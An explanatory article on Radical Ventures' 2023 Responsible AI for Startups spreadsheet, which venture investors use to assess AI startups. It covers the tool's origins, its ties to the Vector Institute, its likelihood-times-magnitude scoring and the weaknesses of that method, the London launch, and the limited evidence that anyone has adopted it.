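# Radical Ventures' Responsible AI for Startups framework (2023)

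## Why an AI investor wrote a risk tool, and how it was made

Responsible AI for Startups (RAIS) is a spreadsheet that helps investors judge the risks of a young AI company before investing in it. Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests only in AI, published it on 31 October 2023 as an open-source resource that other funds could adapt. The Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research institute, helped develop it. Investors use the spreadsheet to consider how a company's product could cause harm, how likely and serious each harm would be, and what the company could do about it. The questions cover social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance, and technical risk.

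Most of what is public about the tool's origins dates from the day of its release. Leah Morris, then a senior director at Radical, and Aaron Rosenberg, a partner, announced it in *Underwriting Responsible AI*. Murad Hemmadi (2023) covered the release for The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, in *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors*. His report adds useful detail but also rests largely on what the tool's makers told him.

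### How venture investors choose and fund startups

A venture capital (VC) fund buys shares in young private companies with money from investors called limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds and endowments. When Radical Ventures (2019) announced its first large fund, of US$350 million, it named TD Bank Group, Wittington Investments and two Canadian public pension investors among the main LPs.

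Many of the companies in such a fund will return little, and the fund depends on a few that grow very large. In *Radical's Jordan Jacobs on investing in AI before its breakout moment* (Hemmadi, 2023), Jacobs, Radical's managing partner, said that 10 or 20 per cent of a fund's companies might become big, and perhaps 35 or 40 per cent of Radical's. Venture investors therefore expect to take risks and want to know what those risks are.

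Due diligence is the set of checks an investor makes on a company before deciding whether to invest. The fund's staff look at the founders, the technology, the market and the company's legal position, and an investment committee then decides. A startup at this stage may have no revenue and no finished product, so much of the checking is conversation. In 2026, on *This uncanny moment*, a podcast episode from the Toronto innovation centre MaRS, Morris recalled sitting in a small room with a couple of founders and asking what guardrails they had put in place and who might end up using the product.

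Radical stays involved with a company after its first investment. According to BetaKit's *Richa Mehta joins Radical Ventures as San Francisco-based partner*, a partner's usual duties include leading investments, sitting on company boards and dealing with LPs. Radical also runs a programme called Velocity, which helps its portfolio companies with hiring, computing infrastructure and sales, according to *Seeding the Future* by CPP Investments, one of its LPs. If a company does well, the fund may invest again to keep its share from shrinking.

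The early period matters partly because a fund can invest only so much in later rounds. Jacobs told Hemmadi that a fund that owns 20 per cent of a company needs US$200 million to keep its share when that company raises US$1 billion. A US$550 million fund cannot do that. An early investor tends to lose some of its stake and bargaining power as larger investors arrive.

An investor that raises a safety problem before it first invests can decline the deal, ask for changes while the product is still easy to change, or make the investment large enough to pay for the fix. Morris and Rosenberg stressed that knowing what tools and processes a company will need lets the fund budget for them. After investing, the fund can use a board seat to keep influencing the company's decisions.

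Some fixes may also pay for themselves. Morris's interviewer on the MaRS podcast recalled an example from an earlier conversation with her, an AI transcription service trained only on native English speakers. The service fails for people with strong accents. Training it on more varied speech makes it fairer and gives the company more potential customers, so an investor has an obvious reason to ask for the change. The example is less relevant to harms that fall on people who will never be customers, where safety and revenue can conflict.

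Radical's investment in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses, shows how early a fund can get involved. Jacobs told Hemmadi that his firm worked with the founders for six months before they incorporated the company. Radical then wrote its first cheque in 2019, and Jacobs joined Cohere's board, according to U of T News' *Jordan Jacobs on AI’s ‘profound’ implications, responsible development*. Jacobs told the story to illustrate the firm's early bet on language models, and it isn't evidence of what Radical asked Cohere to do about safety.

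This kind of influence is probably weaker now than when Radical wrote the tool. Many startups build on models from a few very large companies, and Morris told MaRS that this leaves investors with much less control over dual use, meaning harmful uses of a technology that also has good ones. A fund can question a startup about its own product, but she thinks it has little hope of persuading the startup to give up a popular coding tool because the fund dislikes the maker's usage policy.

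### Radical and the AI market in 2023

Jacobs and three colleagues from Layer 6, a company that supplied AI prediction software to banks, founded Radical in 2017 to pool their own technology investments with those of a small outside group. TD Bank bought Layer 6 in January 2018, and Jacobs left the bank in May 2019 to invest full time. By July 2023 Radical had made 74 deals, according to PitchBook data cited by Hemmadi, and was raising a US$550 million fund. Besides Cohere, it had backed the self-driving vehicle company Waabi and the robotics company Covariant.

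Investors put US$39.5 billion into AI firms across 2,809 deals between January and June 2023, according to the PitchBook figures in Hemmadi. The average deal was about US$14 million. The rest of the venture market was weak, and AI had drawn in investors with little experience in the field. Andre Rojas, director of applied AI projects at the Vector Institute, told Hemmadi that many of the newcomers "may not know the right questions to ask".

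Governments had also become more active since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The UK government was about to host ministers and company executives at Bletchley Park for its AI Safety Summit, which focused on the most advanced "frontier" systems. Radical timed its release for the same week and presented the tool at an investor workshop in London. Canada's federal government had introduced a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI that autumn. The Vector Institute advised on the code and then signed it, according to its annual report, *Helping Canada Win at AI* (2024).

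In July 2023 Jacobs told Hemmadi that Radical's own backers, its limited partners, had asked about AI governance much more in the previous two or three months than a year earlier. He welcomed regulation, as long as it was clear and consistent between countries. A firm that invests only in AI also has a financial interest in good governance, because it has no other sector to fall back on if the public or regulators turn against the technology.

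### The disagreement over precaution

Other investors thought the pressure for caution was itself the danger. On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Radical's release, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a 5,200-word manifesto (Fortune, 2023).

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) regards economic growth as the source of nearly everything good. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but only technology can sustain it, because populations in rich countries are falling and resources are limited. He thinks AI is especially important because it could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder".

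Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology while its dangers remain uncertain, and considers the result perhaps the West's most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime. He then lists ideas that he thinks have demoralised society over six decades, including "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "social responsibility" and "risk management". He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

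The argument is strong when caution keeps a useful product from people who need it. But it holds only if the delay does more harm than it prevents, and Andreessen estimates neither. In the nuclear example, a country failed to build most of a planned industry. An investor who questions a startup for a few hours before funding it holds it back far less, and may catch a fault that would have driven away the company's customers.

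Morris and Rosenberg acknowledged, without naming anyone, that some people thought "trust and safety" measures could impede progress. They answered that venture investors should approach AI with "a sense of shared responsibility", because their money had made the technology possible. Venture funds had backed OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. Morris and Rosenberg counted the models in a well-known academic benchmark and found that venture-funded companies produced 25 significant language models in 2022, while universities and non-profits produced five. Morris told Hemmadi that funds do not usually build AI products but provide the capital that puts them into use.

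Morris and Rosenberg stretched this case by also crediting venture capital with the work of Google and Meta because both companies had once raised it. Both were large public companies by the time their laboratories produced most of the breakthroughs in question, so a venture investor's questions would not have reached them. The claim of responsibility is much stronger for the startups that RAIS addresses, because the fund decides whether a company gets the money.

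The two authors also gave a financial reason, arguing that good diligence can raise an investment's long-term value and lower its risk. Rosenberg told Hemmadi that founders who welcomed a discussion of what could go wrong were more attractive to Radical.

Hemmadi contrasted the tool with Andreessen's manifesto and reported a reply from Rojas, who said that Radical and Vector had not designed it to slow down AI or even deal making. They wanted to encourage reasonable action on people's concerns, much as financial firms already do with other kinds of risk. The design partly supports Rojas, since Radical set no threshold of acceptable risk for other funds and did not tell them to avoid any application. But Radical had itself turned down some startups over AI safety risks, so this kind of diligence can stop a deal. Whether a rejection slows a company down will depend on whether the next fund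 asks the same questions.

Despite this dispute, Jacobs, like Andreessen, expected AI to help cure cancers and ease the climate crisis. He concluded that governments should restrain bad uses so that the good ones could go ahead.

### From in-house practice to public spreadsheet

Rosenberg told Hemmadi that Radical had long considered whether the companies it might fund were developing AI responsibly, and that it had spent the previous six months turning this practice into a tool for others. That puts the start of the work around the end of April 2023, close to when, by Jacobs's account, LPs began asking more about governance. Their questions may have prompted the project, though nobody at Radical has said so.

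Morris oversaw Radical's responsible AI strategy and ran the Velocity programme. She had studied the economics of AI at the University of Toronto and worked on policy at the UN's migration agency, according to her staff profile, Radical Ventures' *Leah Morris*. Rosenberg led the firm's investing in Europe from London and had previously been head of strategy and operations at the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Radical Ventures' *Aaron Rosenberg*. Rojas spoke for the Vector Institute's technical contribution.

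RAIS draws on an extensive review of responsible AI studies and principles from institutes and experts, Morris told Hemmadi. The result is a risk register, a table of possible harms with a rating and a response for each. Companies in many industries already keep such registers, and Morris and Rosenberg chose the format because it guides a discussion without dictating the outcome. They wanted RAIS to support an investment committee's thinking and warned against using it as a checklist.

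Radical also worked with Vector to bring the framework into line with the institute's AI Trust and Safety Principles. The Vector Institute (2023) had issued these on 14 June, during the six months of work on RAIS. It built on the approach of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and on discussions with companies and regulators. There are six principles:

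1. AI should benefit humans and the planet. This includes fair access to AI and attention to its effects on work, education, competition and the environment.
2. AI systems should reflect democratic values, among them human rights and the rule of law, and should comply with legislation.
3. AI systems must respect the privacy and security of individuals.
4. AI systems should remain robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycles, which requires continual assessment of their risks.
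5. Oversight should include responsible disclosure, so that people can understand and challenge the results an AI system gives them.
6. Organisations should be accountable for the AI systems they deploy or operate. Vector adds that legislation and regulation are necessary.

Vector's principles overlap heavily with RAIS in subject, but Vector's first principle also explicitly rules out developing lethal autonomous weapons or manipulative methods of driving engagement, including political coercion. Radical left each fund to decide what it would refuse to finance. Two investors could therefore assess the same weapons company with RAIS, use it as its makers intended, and reach opposite decisions.

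### Vector's role and its ties to Radical

Vector has described its role in more than one way. The Vector Institute's *Resources* web page credits it with "technical advisory" support. In the 2023–24 annual report, the institute's chief executive, Tony Gaffney, listed the "co-development" of RAIS among the year's achievements, but a later page of the same report refers only to "technical advice". Jacobs told U of T News in 2024 that Radical had launched the framework in partnership with Vector. "Co-development" suggests that Vector helped write the tool, while "advice" suggests that it commented on Radical's work. None of these descriptions specifies which parts came from Vector.

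Morris and Rosenberg also gave Vector a continuing role as a "technology partner" that would keep model evaluations up to date and contribute to the advice on reducing risks.

How much weight an investor should give Vector's involvement depends partly on its independence from Radical, and the two organisations have been close from the start. Jacobs and Tomi Poutanen, who co-founded Radical, also co-founded Vector in 2017 with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the former TD Bank chief executive Ed Clark and others. Vector's launch announcement, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017), lists Jacobs as a member of its first board. Clark chaired that board, and in 2019 Radical announced that he was joining the firm as a partner. He still chaired Vector in March 2024, by which time Jacobs had left the board. The 2019 announcement doesn't show whether Clark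 was still a Radical partner when RAIS came out.

There are also financial links, mostly small. Cohere sponsors Vector at the lowest tier, which cost C$20,000 a year in 2017. TD Bank is a top-tier sponsor of Vector and was a main limited partner in Radical's 2019 fund. But Vector is a non-profit, and most of its money comes from governments. According to the accounts in the Vector Institute report, they supplied about 59 per cent of its C$35.3 million revenue in the year to March 2024, while all its industry partners together supplied 28 per cent. The personal ties therefore matter more than the money. Those ties do not show that Vector was lenient with Radical, but they make its help poor evidence that a disinterested outsider examined the framework and found it sound.

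## How the framework scores a startup's risks

Radical described RAIS as open source, but public searches do not find the spreadsheet itself. Its exact questions, columns and rating scale are therefore unknown, and any account of how it works must rely on Morris and Rosenberg's announcement and Hemmadi's report. The announcement also does not specify a licence, which would normally state whether people may copy and change the work. Morris and Rosenberg evidently meant to allow changes, though, because they expected each fund's version to be unique.

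### Listing and rating threats

A risk register usually lists each harm with its rating, the planned response and who will deal with it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook of this kind for recording risks, their assessment and the planned response, though teams may use an existing register if it tracks enough information. A register helps an investment committee because a concern raised in one meeting stays on the list until someone deals with it.

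Investors using RAIS score each threat on how likely it is and how large its consequences would be. In early 2024 Morris described the same method in MaRS's *Not just a numbers game* and traced it to the non-profit sector, where organisations have to decide whether a project will do more good than harm. She thought anyone dealing with an AI tool could use a simple version of it by asking what the benefits and risks are and whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

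Rosenberg also spoke of weighing benefits, but he and Morris described a score only for threats. A committee would presumably weigh the benefits in discussion. That may be enough for financial benefits, since investors usually consider a company's potential profits already. It is less clear how they would compare, for example, a benefit to patients with a risk to the same patients' privacy.

### The three areas of risk

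Social and ethical impact includes sensitive or unintended uses that could hurt people or violate human rights. A use can be sensitive even when the product works as planned, for example when software helps decide who gets a job. Unintended uses are harder to list because they depend on the customers. Shift (2026), a non-profit that works on business and human rights, gives the examples of facial recognition used to intimidate or imprison activists and ultrasound machines used by clinics for sex-selective abortions. Shift is especially concerned about buyers who are already inclined towards the harmful use, so an investor needs to ask who the customers will be. It also suggests asking how a company would find out about misuse, though a startup with no customers can only describe what it plans to do.

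Regulatory compliance covers intellectual property, privacy and liability. An investor might ask whether the company had the right to train its model on the data it used, whether it may keep the personal information it collects, and who pays if the system makes an expensive mistake. The answers depend partly on laws that do not exist yet. The European Union's draft AI law of April 2021 ran to 125 pages and did not mention generative AI, according to MaRS's *The rapid growth of responsible AI*. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, so an investor who had used that draft to rate a chatbot company's legal risk would soon have had to redo the rating.

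Technical risk includes how much scientific and real-world proof supports a product. Knockri, a startup that uses AI to assess job applicants, shows why an investor should ask for both. The company told MaRS that structured behavioural interviews, the kind its software scores, predict job performance twice as well as personality tests, but this research came from Knockri itself. It also said that its system had reviewed 232 hours of interviews for a defence department in three days, work that would have taken several recruiters at least three weeks. The defence project is good evidence that the system is fast, but an investor would need to find out how the people it rated highly later did in the job to know whether it is accurate.

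Neither Radical's announcement nor Hemmadi's report mentions questions about governance, such as who in the company can stop a release or whether the board hears about failures. No public description mentions a rating of how mature a company's safety practices are. The spreadsheet may contain both. Hemmadi wrote that investors could use it to assess startups' safety practices as well as their risks, and Jacobs told U of T News that it covered "responsibility and safety considerations".

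A full maturity rating takes a lot of work. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) defines 24 dimensions on which an organisation can identify its current level and the level it wants to reach. The dimensions draw on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners. Most of a full rating would be wasted on two founders with a prototype, who have few established practices to rate. It would be more useful to a fund deciding whether to invest again in a company that had grown to 100 people.

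### From a threat to an investment decision

An investor first has to name a threat precisely enough to do something about it. For example, the company can test whether "the system gives lower scores to applicants with strong accents", while "the system may be biased" is too vague to rate. The investor then rates how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

Users next look for ways to mitigate the risks they have identified. RAIS supplies mitigation strategies, and Morris and Rosenberg wanted investors to draw on best practices from sources such as critical algorithm studies, the academic study of algorithms' social effects. Users judge for themselves how well a mitigation would work. Teams using Tradewind's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a US defence resource, are asked to record the risk that remains after mitigation, called residual risk. A fund could do the same by scoring each threat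 before and after mitigation, though it isn't known whether RAIS has a column for this.

The Tradewind toolkit lists three alternatives to reducing a risk, which are avoiding it, transferring it to someone else and accepting it. For a venture fund, avoiding a risk usually means declining the deal, and transferring it might mean requiring the company to buy insurance. Accepting it means investing anyway, as venture funds routinely do with commercial risks.

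If the fund wants to invest, it needs to know what the mitigation will cost so it can budget for it, so a serious risk can lead to a larger cheque. The risk can also affect what the fund does after investing. For example, Radical's Velocity programme could have helped a company recruit a privacy engineer or someone to run fairness tests, though Radical has not published a case in which this happened.

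### An invented example

The company, ratings and costs below are invented. The example also assumes a scale of 1 to 5 and a score calculated by multiplying likelihood by magnitude, a common practice in risk registers.

Suppose a startup is raising US$4 million for software that scores recorded interviews and ranks job applicants for employers. A fund considering whether to invest the full amount identifies one threat in each area.

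| Threat | Score before | Mitigation | Score after | Cost | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rankings for some groups, for reasons unrelated to the job (social and ethical) | 4 × 4 = 16 | Retrain without past hiring decisions; compare results across groups | 2 × 4 = 8 | US$240,000 | 6% |
| Unlawful storage of interview recordings (regulatory) | 3 × 3 = 9 | Record audio only; delete files after 90 days; pay for a legal review | 2 × 2 = 4 | US$60,000 | 1.5% |
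| Scores that do not predict job performance (technical) | 3 × 4 = 12 | Compare scores with later performance at two employers | 2 × 4 = 8 | US$180,000 | 4.5% |

The investor rates unfair rankings as likely because the startup trained its model on employers' past decisions, which may have been biased. The proposed fix resembles the approach of Knockri, which told MaRS that it designed its algorithm not to use historical hiring data and that it monitors predictions across groups. Retraining makes unfair rankings less likely, but the magnitude stays at 4 because a wrongly rejected applicant loses just as much as before. For the recordings, both likelihood and magnitude fall because the company is less likely to break the law and a leak would expose less about fewer people.

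Unlike the other measures, the performance study does not improve the product. The lower score after the study depends on the company changing or withdrawing a scoring method that fails. An investor might reasonably leave the rating at 12 until the results come in.

The three mitigations cost US$480,000, or 12 per cent of the US$4 million round. If the founders had planned to spend the round evenly over 18 months, that is a little more than two months' spending. The fund could leave the round as it is and accept that the company will need to raise again sooner, or it could invest US$4.48 million. If both sides value the company at US$16 million before the investment, US$4 million would buy 20 per cent of it and US$4.48 million nearly 22 per cent, so the founders would give up about two more percentage points of ownership. Some founders would prefer to keep that stake and raise again sooner.

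### Problems with the scores

The totals in the example are less informative than they look. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed such ratings mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood level and a severity level into one rating. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10 per cent, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

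Multiplying ratings can give very different threats the same score. A rare catastrophe rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for magnitude scores 5, and so does a constant nuisance rated 5 and 1. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cause US$100 million of harm, while the nuisance is nearly certain and causes US$10,000. The expected harm, or probability multiplied by loss, is US$500,000 a year for the catastrophe and about US$10,000 for the nuisance. Despite the equal scores, the catastrophe is about 50 times worse on average, and the average understates the difference if the catastrophe would do irreparable damage.

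Cox also showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order, especially when the more severe harms are the less frequent ones. A simple matrix might measure likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each into a low half and a high half. A threat with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so it gets the lowest rating. Another with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is high on severity, so it gets a medium rating. But the expected harm, likelihood times severity, is 0.14 for the first threat and only 0.065 for the second. Cox found that when most of the risks follow this pattern, a decision based on the matrix can be worse than a random one. AI products may often fit the pattern, with small errors every day and serious harm only occasionally.

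The scores are also a poor guide to spending, because a point does not represent a fixed amount of harm. In the invented example, fixing the storage of recordings lowers its score from 9 to 4 for US$60,000, or US$12,000 a point. Fixing the unfair rankings lowers their score from 16 to 8 at US$30,000 a point. The rankings fix costs more per point but could protect far more people. A fund would do better to estimate, even roughly, how many applicants each fix would help and by how much.

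RAIS may not multiply its ratings, since Morris and Rosenberg said only that the score is based on likelihood and magnitude. Cox's criticism still applies if investors sort threats into a few levels and rank them by the combined result. They could avoid much of this problem by keeping the two ratings separate and discussing every threat of the highest magnitude, however unlikely.

It is harder to decide whose loss the magnitude should measure. A fund can lose no more than it invested, even if the product harms thousands of people outside the deal. The social and ethical part of RAIS suggests that Radical wanted investors to count harm to the public, but Radical has not publicly explained how they should weigh that harm against their own losses. Two careful investors could rate the same threat 2 and 5 if one scored the loss to the fund and the other scored the harm to the public.

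Investors rate severity themselves, and they may be poor judges of it. Only 14 per cent of venture investors in a survey cited by UK Private Capital (2026) considered their firm's AI risk assessment good. A partner who has spent weeks winning over a founder may also rate the threats too generously, particularly in the score after mitigation, which depends on work that nobody has done yet. A fund could ask someone with no stake in the deal to rate the threats separately and then discuss the differences.

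Radical set no threshold, so a fund does not have to act on any score. One committee might reject the hiring company over its score of 16, another might invest without paying for any of the fixes, and both would have used RAIS.

### Radical's case for discussion over a checklist

Radical responds to many of these objections by saying that the scores were never meant to be conclusive. Rosenberg told Hemmadi that the tool was a way to "ensure that you have done your diligence" on the different risks and benefits. On this view, if one investor gives a 2 and another gives a 5, the disagreement is useful because both have to explain their scores.

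A good reason to avoid a checklist is that yes-or-no questions can encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this problem in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, their large set of questions for assessing AI risks. A startup that sells hiring software could truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for bias?" after running one test on 50 of its own employees. An investor who has to rate how likely the software is to rank candidates unfairly is more likely to ask what the test involved.

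But a checklist guarantees that someone asks about every item on it, whereas what an open discussion covers depends on who takes part. The newcomers to AI whom Radical and Vector wanted to help would also find it hardest to judge how serious a technical fault was or whether a mitigation would work. A short list of compulsory questions followed by a discussion might serve them better, and the published description of RAIS does not rule out adding such a list.

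The defence is also weaker once a committee starts comparing totals, because people tend to treat a 16 as worse than a 12 even when they know both numbers are guesses. If the scores are only meant to start a conversation, words such as "likely" and "severe" would work almost as well and would be harder to add up.

### What founders disclose

The assessment depends on what the fund knows about the company, much of which comes from the founders. Hemmadi pointed out that startups might not want to tell investors everything that could go wrong with their products. Rosenberg's preference for founders who welcome the discussion addresses this problem by treating their reaction as informative.

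This is partly convincing. Founders who have thought about how their product could fail will usually discuss it in more detail than those who haven't, and an investor who will work with them for years has reason to value that. But once founders learn that investors reward openness, they might volunteer a few modest problems, each with a solution ready, and leave out the serious one.

Morris has since described founders who do something similar with their business plans. She told MaRS in 2026 that she had met many young people who had learned how to talk to investors but had little to say. She was more concerned about their "willingness to lie", and had seen entirely fake projections. She thought most investors could spot such founders within a couple of calls. That may be true of an invented sales forecast, because an investor can check it with the supposed customers. A flaw in a hiring model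 is harder to detect from a conversation, and the founders may not know about it themselves.

Competition among investors makes the questioning even harder. Morris described a market in which some founders from well-known laboratories could get enormous valuations based on their reputations. A founder with several offers can choose the fund that asks the fewest questions, so an investor may have to decide whether a reluctant founder is hiding something or just busy.

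A risk register could make honest founders look worse. A founder who admits to six threats will appear riskier than a rival who mentions two, even if the rival has the same six. Rosenberg's approach corrects for this only if the committee remembers to credit candour when it reads the scores. Evidence that does not depend on how candid the founder is would be more reliable. For the hiring company, a fund could ask for the test data and compare the groups itself, or pay a firm that stress-tests AI tools, such as Toronto's Armilla AI, to do it.

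### Investments that Radical declined

Radical has turned down startups over AI safety risks, which is the only public evidence that its diligence has changed a funding decision. The firm did not name the companies, and Hemmadi's report does not give their number, the dates of the rejections or the risks involved. The rejections may predate the spreadsheet, since Radical was asking about such risks before it wrote RAIS.

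Radical has a fair reason not to name the startups it declined. If a well-known AI fund publicly called a startup unsafe, the startup might struggle to raise money anywhere and would have little chance to dispute a judgement made in private. Radical could still have said how many deals it declined and for what kinds of risk. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether safety was the deciding factor or just another reason to reject companies the firm already doubted.

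## The London launch, and the framework's use and reception since

Radical presented RAIS to other investors at noon on 31 October 2023, the day before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The session was held at Phoenix Court, a London venture capital group, as part of the AI Fringe, a series of events across the UK alongside the Summit. According to its own report, the AI Fringe was separate from the Summit and aimed to widen the discussion beyond the safety of frontier AI and to include views from industry, civil society, academia and historically underrepresented communities.

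Most of the talks were at the British Library, where the theme on 31 October was "Defining AI safety in practice", according to AIhub's *AI Fringe watch on demand* (2023). RAIS fitted that theme better than the Summit's, because few of the startups that investors would assess with it were building frontier models, and most of its questions were about how a small company's product might affect its users.

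### The session at Phoenix Court

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies how data and AI affect society, led the session. Like Rosenberg, he had worked at Google DeepMind, where he researched ethics and policy and ran internal AI ethics projects, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Andrew Strait*.

The two public accounts of the session differ. In their announcement that day, Morris and Rosenberg called it a workshop and said they would go through case studies of how investors could apply RAIS to companies likely to have a material impact on society. *Responsible AI as part of the AI Fringe*, by the host, Phoenix Court, describes a panel that debated transparency, human rights and regulatory concerns, and does not mention RAIS. The date, leader and partner firm all match, so this was almost certainly the same session. It may have included both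 the debate and the case studies, but only Radical's account mentions the case studies, and it was written beforehand.

Neither account names the funds that attended or gives their number, so there is no way to check whether any of them later adopted the tool. Neither account mentions an assessment of RAIS by Strait or his institute, and leading a discussion of the framework does not imply endorsing it.

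### What happened to the plans for wider use

Radical wanted the launch to start a larger effort. Morris and Rosenberg expected each fund to adapt the framework to its own principles for responsible investment. They hoped funds would then share real assessments, with identifying details removed, to build a repository of examples. Radical and Vector would publish fictionalised case studies to show how to use the tool, according to Hemmadi, and Vector would keep the model evaluations up to date.

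General web searches turn up no repository, no redacted case from any fund and no published case study. Such searches can miss paywalled articles and would not find cases that funds exchanged privately, but a repository meant to help strangers adopt the tool should be easy to find.

The examples mattered because RAIS relies heavily on judgement. An investor unsure whether a flaw in a medical product deserves a middling rating or the highest could have looked at how several experienced funds had rated similar products, and seen how far those funds disagreed.

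Redacted cases were bound to be hard to collect. Removing a company's name may not disguise it when only a few startups make that kind of product. A case about a deal the fund declined could damage the startup, and a case about a deal the fund made would reveal the weaknesses of a company it partly owns. A fund might also worry that a written record of a known risk would be used against it if the harm later occurred. Every fund would benefit from reading other funds' cases but would take on these risks by sharing its own.

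None of this explains the lack of fictionalised case studies, which would have exposed no real company and taken only some of Radical's and Vector's time. Radical apparently had case studies ready for the London workshop, so much of the work may already have been done. This is the clearest example of a promise the two organisations could have kept on their own, but there is no public sign that they did.

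Vector's promise is harder to check. Morris and Rosenberg did not explain what they meant by "model evaluations", but presumably they meant tests of the AI models on which startups build their products. Vector did continue to test models. It said in its 2023–24 annual report that it had been the first AI institution to evaluate Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and had done so shortly after the model's public release. Vector does not connect that work to RAIS in the report, and an outsider without the spreadsheet cannot tell which models it covers. Any evaluations left unchanged since October 2023 would be of little use now, because few startups would still choose the models of that time.

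Funds may have made their own versions of the framework, as expected, without leaving any trace. A fund could copy the spreadsheet, rewrite half the questions for health care companies, rename it and never mention Radical. Morris and Rosenberg had invited that kind of adaptation. The absence of known users is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it would be for a product that customers have to buy or register.

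The same freedom made it harder to improve the original. If each fund keeps a private copy of a spreadsheet, what it learns stays in that copy unless someone collects it. Hemmadi reported that Radical and Vector hoped the tool would evolve as investors and companies used it. Searches find no later version of RAIS and no public process for suggesting changes, which open-source software projects usually have.

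Radical had one possible way to get the framework to other funds. Morris and Rosenberg wrote that the firm was collaborating with a coalition of investors and technology executives, which they called Responsible AI Labs, and had signed the coalition's voluntary commitment to responsible AI. They did not say that the coalition would distribute or recommend the framework.

### Who has mentioned RAIS

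There is no public evidence that any fund other than Radical has used RAIS. Most mentions found in searches come from Radical, Vector, or pages featuring someone who worked at Radical.

Hemmadi's article for The Logic is the only independent news report among them. It includes a sceptical prediction by Rojas that is not in Radical's announcement, but it came out on launch day, too early to report on anyone else's experience.

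The closest sign of interest from another fund is a podcast by Seedcamp, a European fund that invests in very young companies. The show notes for Seedcamp's *The impact of AI innovations* list the RAIS framework first, above the links to the speakers and their firms, but the guest was Rosenberg, one of the two people who had announced it. He discussed venture capital's role in responsible AI with Carlos Espinal, the host, and Tom Wilson, a Seedcamp partner. Nothing in the show notes suggests that Seedcamp used the framework on a deal.

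Vector's annual report has a short item on RAIS under the heading "Driving safe AI for the venture capital industry". Vector, which helped make the framework, calls it "comprehensive" and says it gives investors "the essential tools they need". Vector gave no number of users or downloads.

Vector was more specific about some of its other tools. The same report names three health organisations that use CyclOps, Vector's software for evaluating and monitoring medical AI. One of them, Toronto's University Health Network, used it to find and correct bias in an algorithm that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. On its resources page, the Vector Institute says that almost 100 people used another tool, Kaleidoscope, more than 700,000 times in 2022–23. Vector could more easily get such figures for software its own engineers had built, and RAIS was only five months old when the reporting year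 ended in March 2024. The lack of figures for RAIS is unsurprising, but without them the report provides no evidence of adoption.

Jacobs, Radical's managing partner, was still promoting RAIS in 2024. In an interview with U of T News that year, he called it "a practical tool to help VCs assess early-stage AI companies", nearly the same words Morris and Rosenberg had used in October 2023. He also repeated their description of venture investors as "the underwriters of tomorrow's innovations". He did not mention any other fund's experience with the framework.

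### Whether Radical kept using it

The best evidence of the framework's use comes from Radical itself. Parasvil Patel, a Radical partner, said of the framework, "We use that in our investment process", according to RFK Human Rights, a US human rights organisation. Radical had already released the tool by then, so his remark suggests that the firm continued to use it after the launch. The remark does not show how often the investment committee looks at the scores or how much they affect its decisions.

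RFK Human Rights also reported that Radical's term sheets, the short documents that set out the main conditions of an investment, include a clause asking companies to adopt a policy for the ethical use of AI. A fund completes the RAIS risk register while it is deciding whether to invest, but it has mostly decided by the time it offers a term sheet. Radical can refer to the clause later, when one of its partners may sit on the company's board. Because a policy is easy to write, the clause's value depends on whether Radical checks that the company follows its policy.

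Radical's blog contains little about RAIS after 2023. Only two of the 273 articles in its online archive, as of August 2026, have titles that refer to the framework. Both are from October 2023; one is the announcement, and the other has almost the same headline as Hemmadi's article. The last item in the "Policy & Society" category is from April 2024 and is about Canada's plans for computing infrastructure. Later titles are mostly about investments, research and founders, so the firm seems to have lost interest in writing about the subject.

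That does not prove that the firm stopped using the tool. The archive is incomplete. Radical Ventures' *Radical Reads’ 2023 AI Highlights*, a review of the year published in December 2023, repeats two paragraphs of the RAIS announcement almost word for word but is missing from the list. Other posts about RAIS could be missing too. Articles may also discuss the framework without naming it in their titles.

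A fund has little reason to write about its routine checks. Radical was making such checks before it had a framework to announce, and it could have continued afterwards with just as little publicity. The archive is good evidence that Radical stopped promoting RAIS prominently, but we can learn little from it about what the investment committee does.

### Investors or founders

Radical addressed the tool to investors, and Vector did the same in its annual report. But on its resources page, Vector describes RAIS as "a guide for early-stage companies" for which AI is a meaningful part of the product. The wording there may just be careless, though Rojas, who spoke for Vector at the launch, had also expected startups to be the main users.

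Although he was helping to launch a tool for venture firms, he told Hemmadi that startups seeking investment and trying to understand their own impact would be more likely to use it than financiers. He said venture firms would "try to come up with their own thing, just for a branding exercise".

Founders have good reasons to use the framework. They know more than any investor about how their product works, and they can change the design while changes are still cheap. Founders who have worked through the likely harms before meeting a fund will also have better answers and can include the cost of fixes in the amount they seek to raise.

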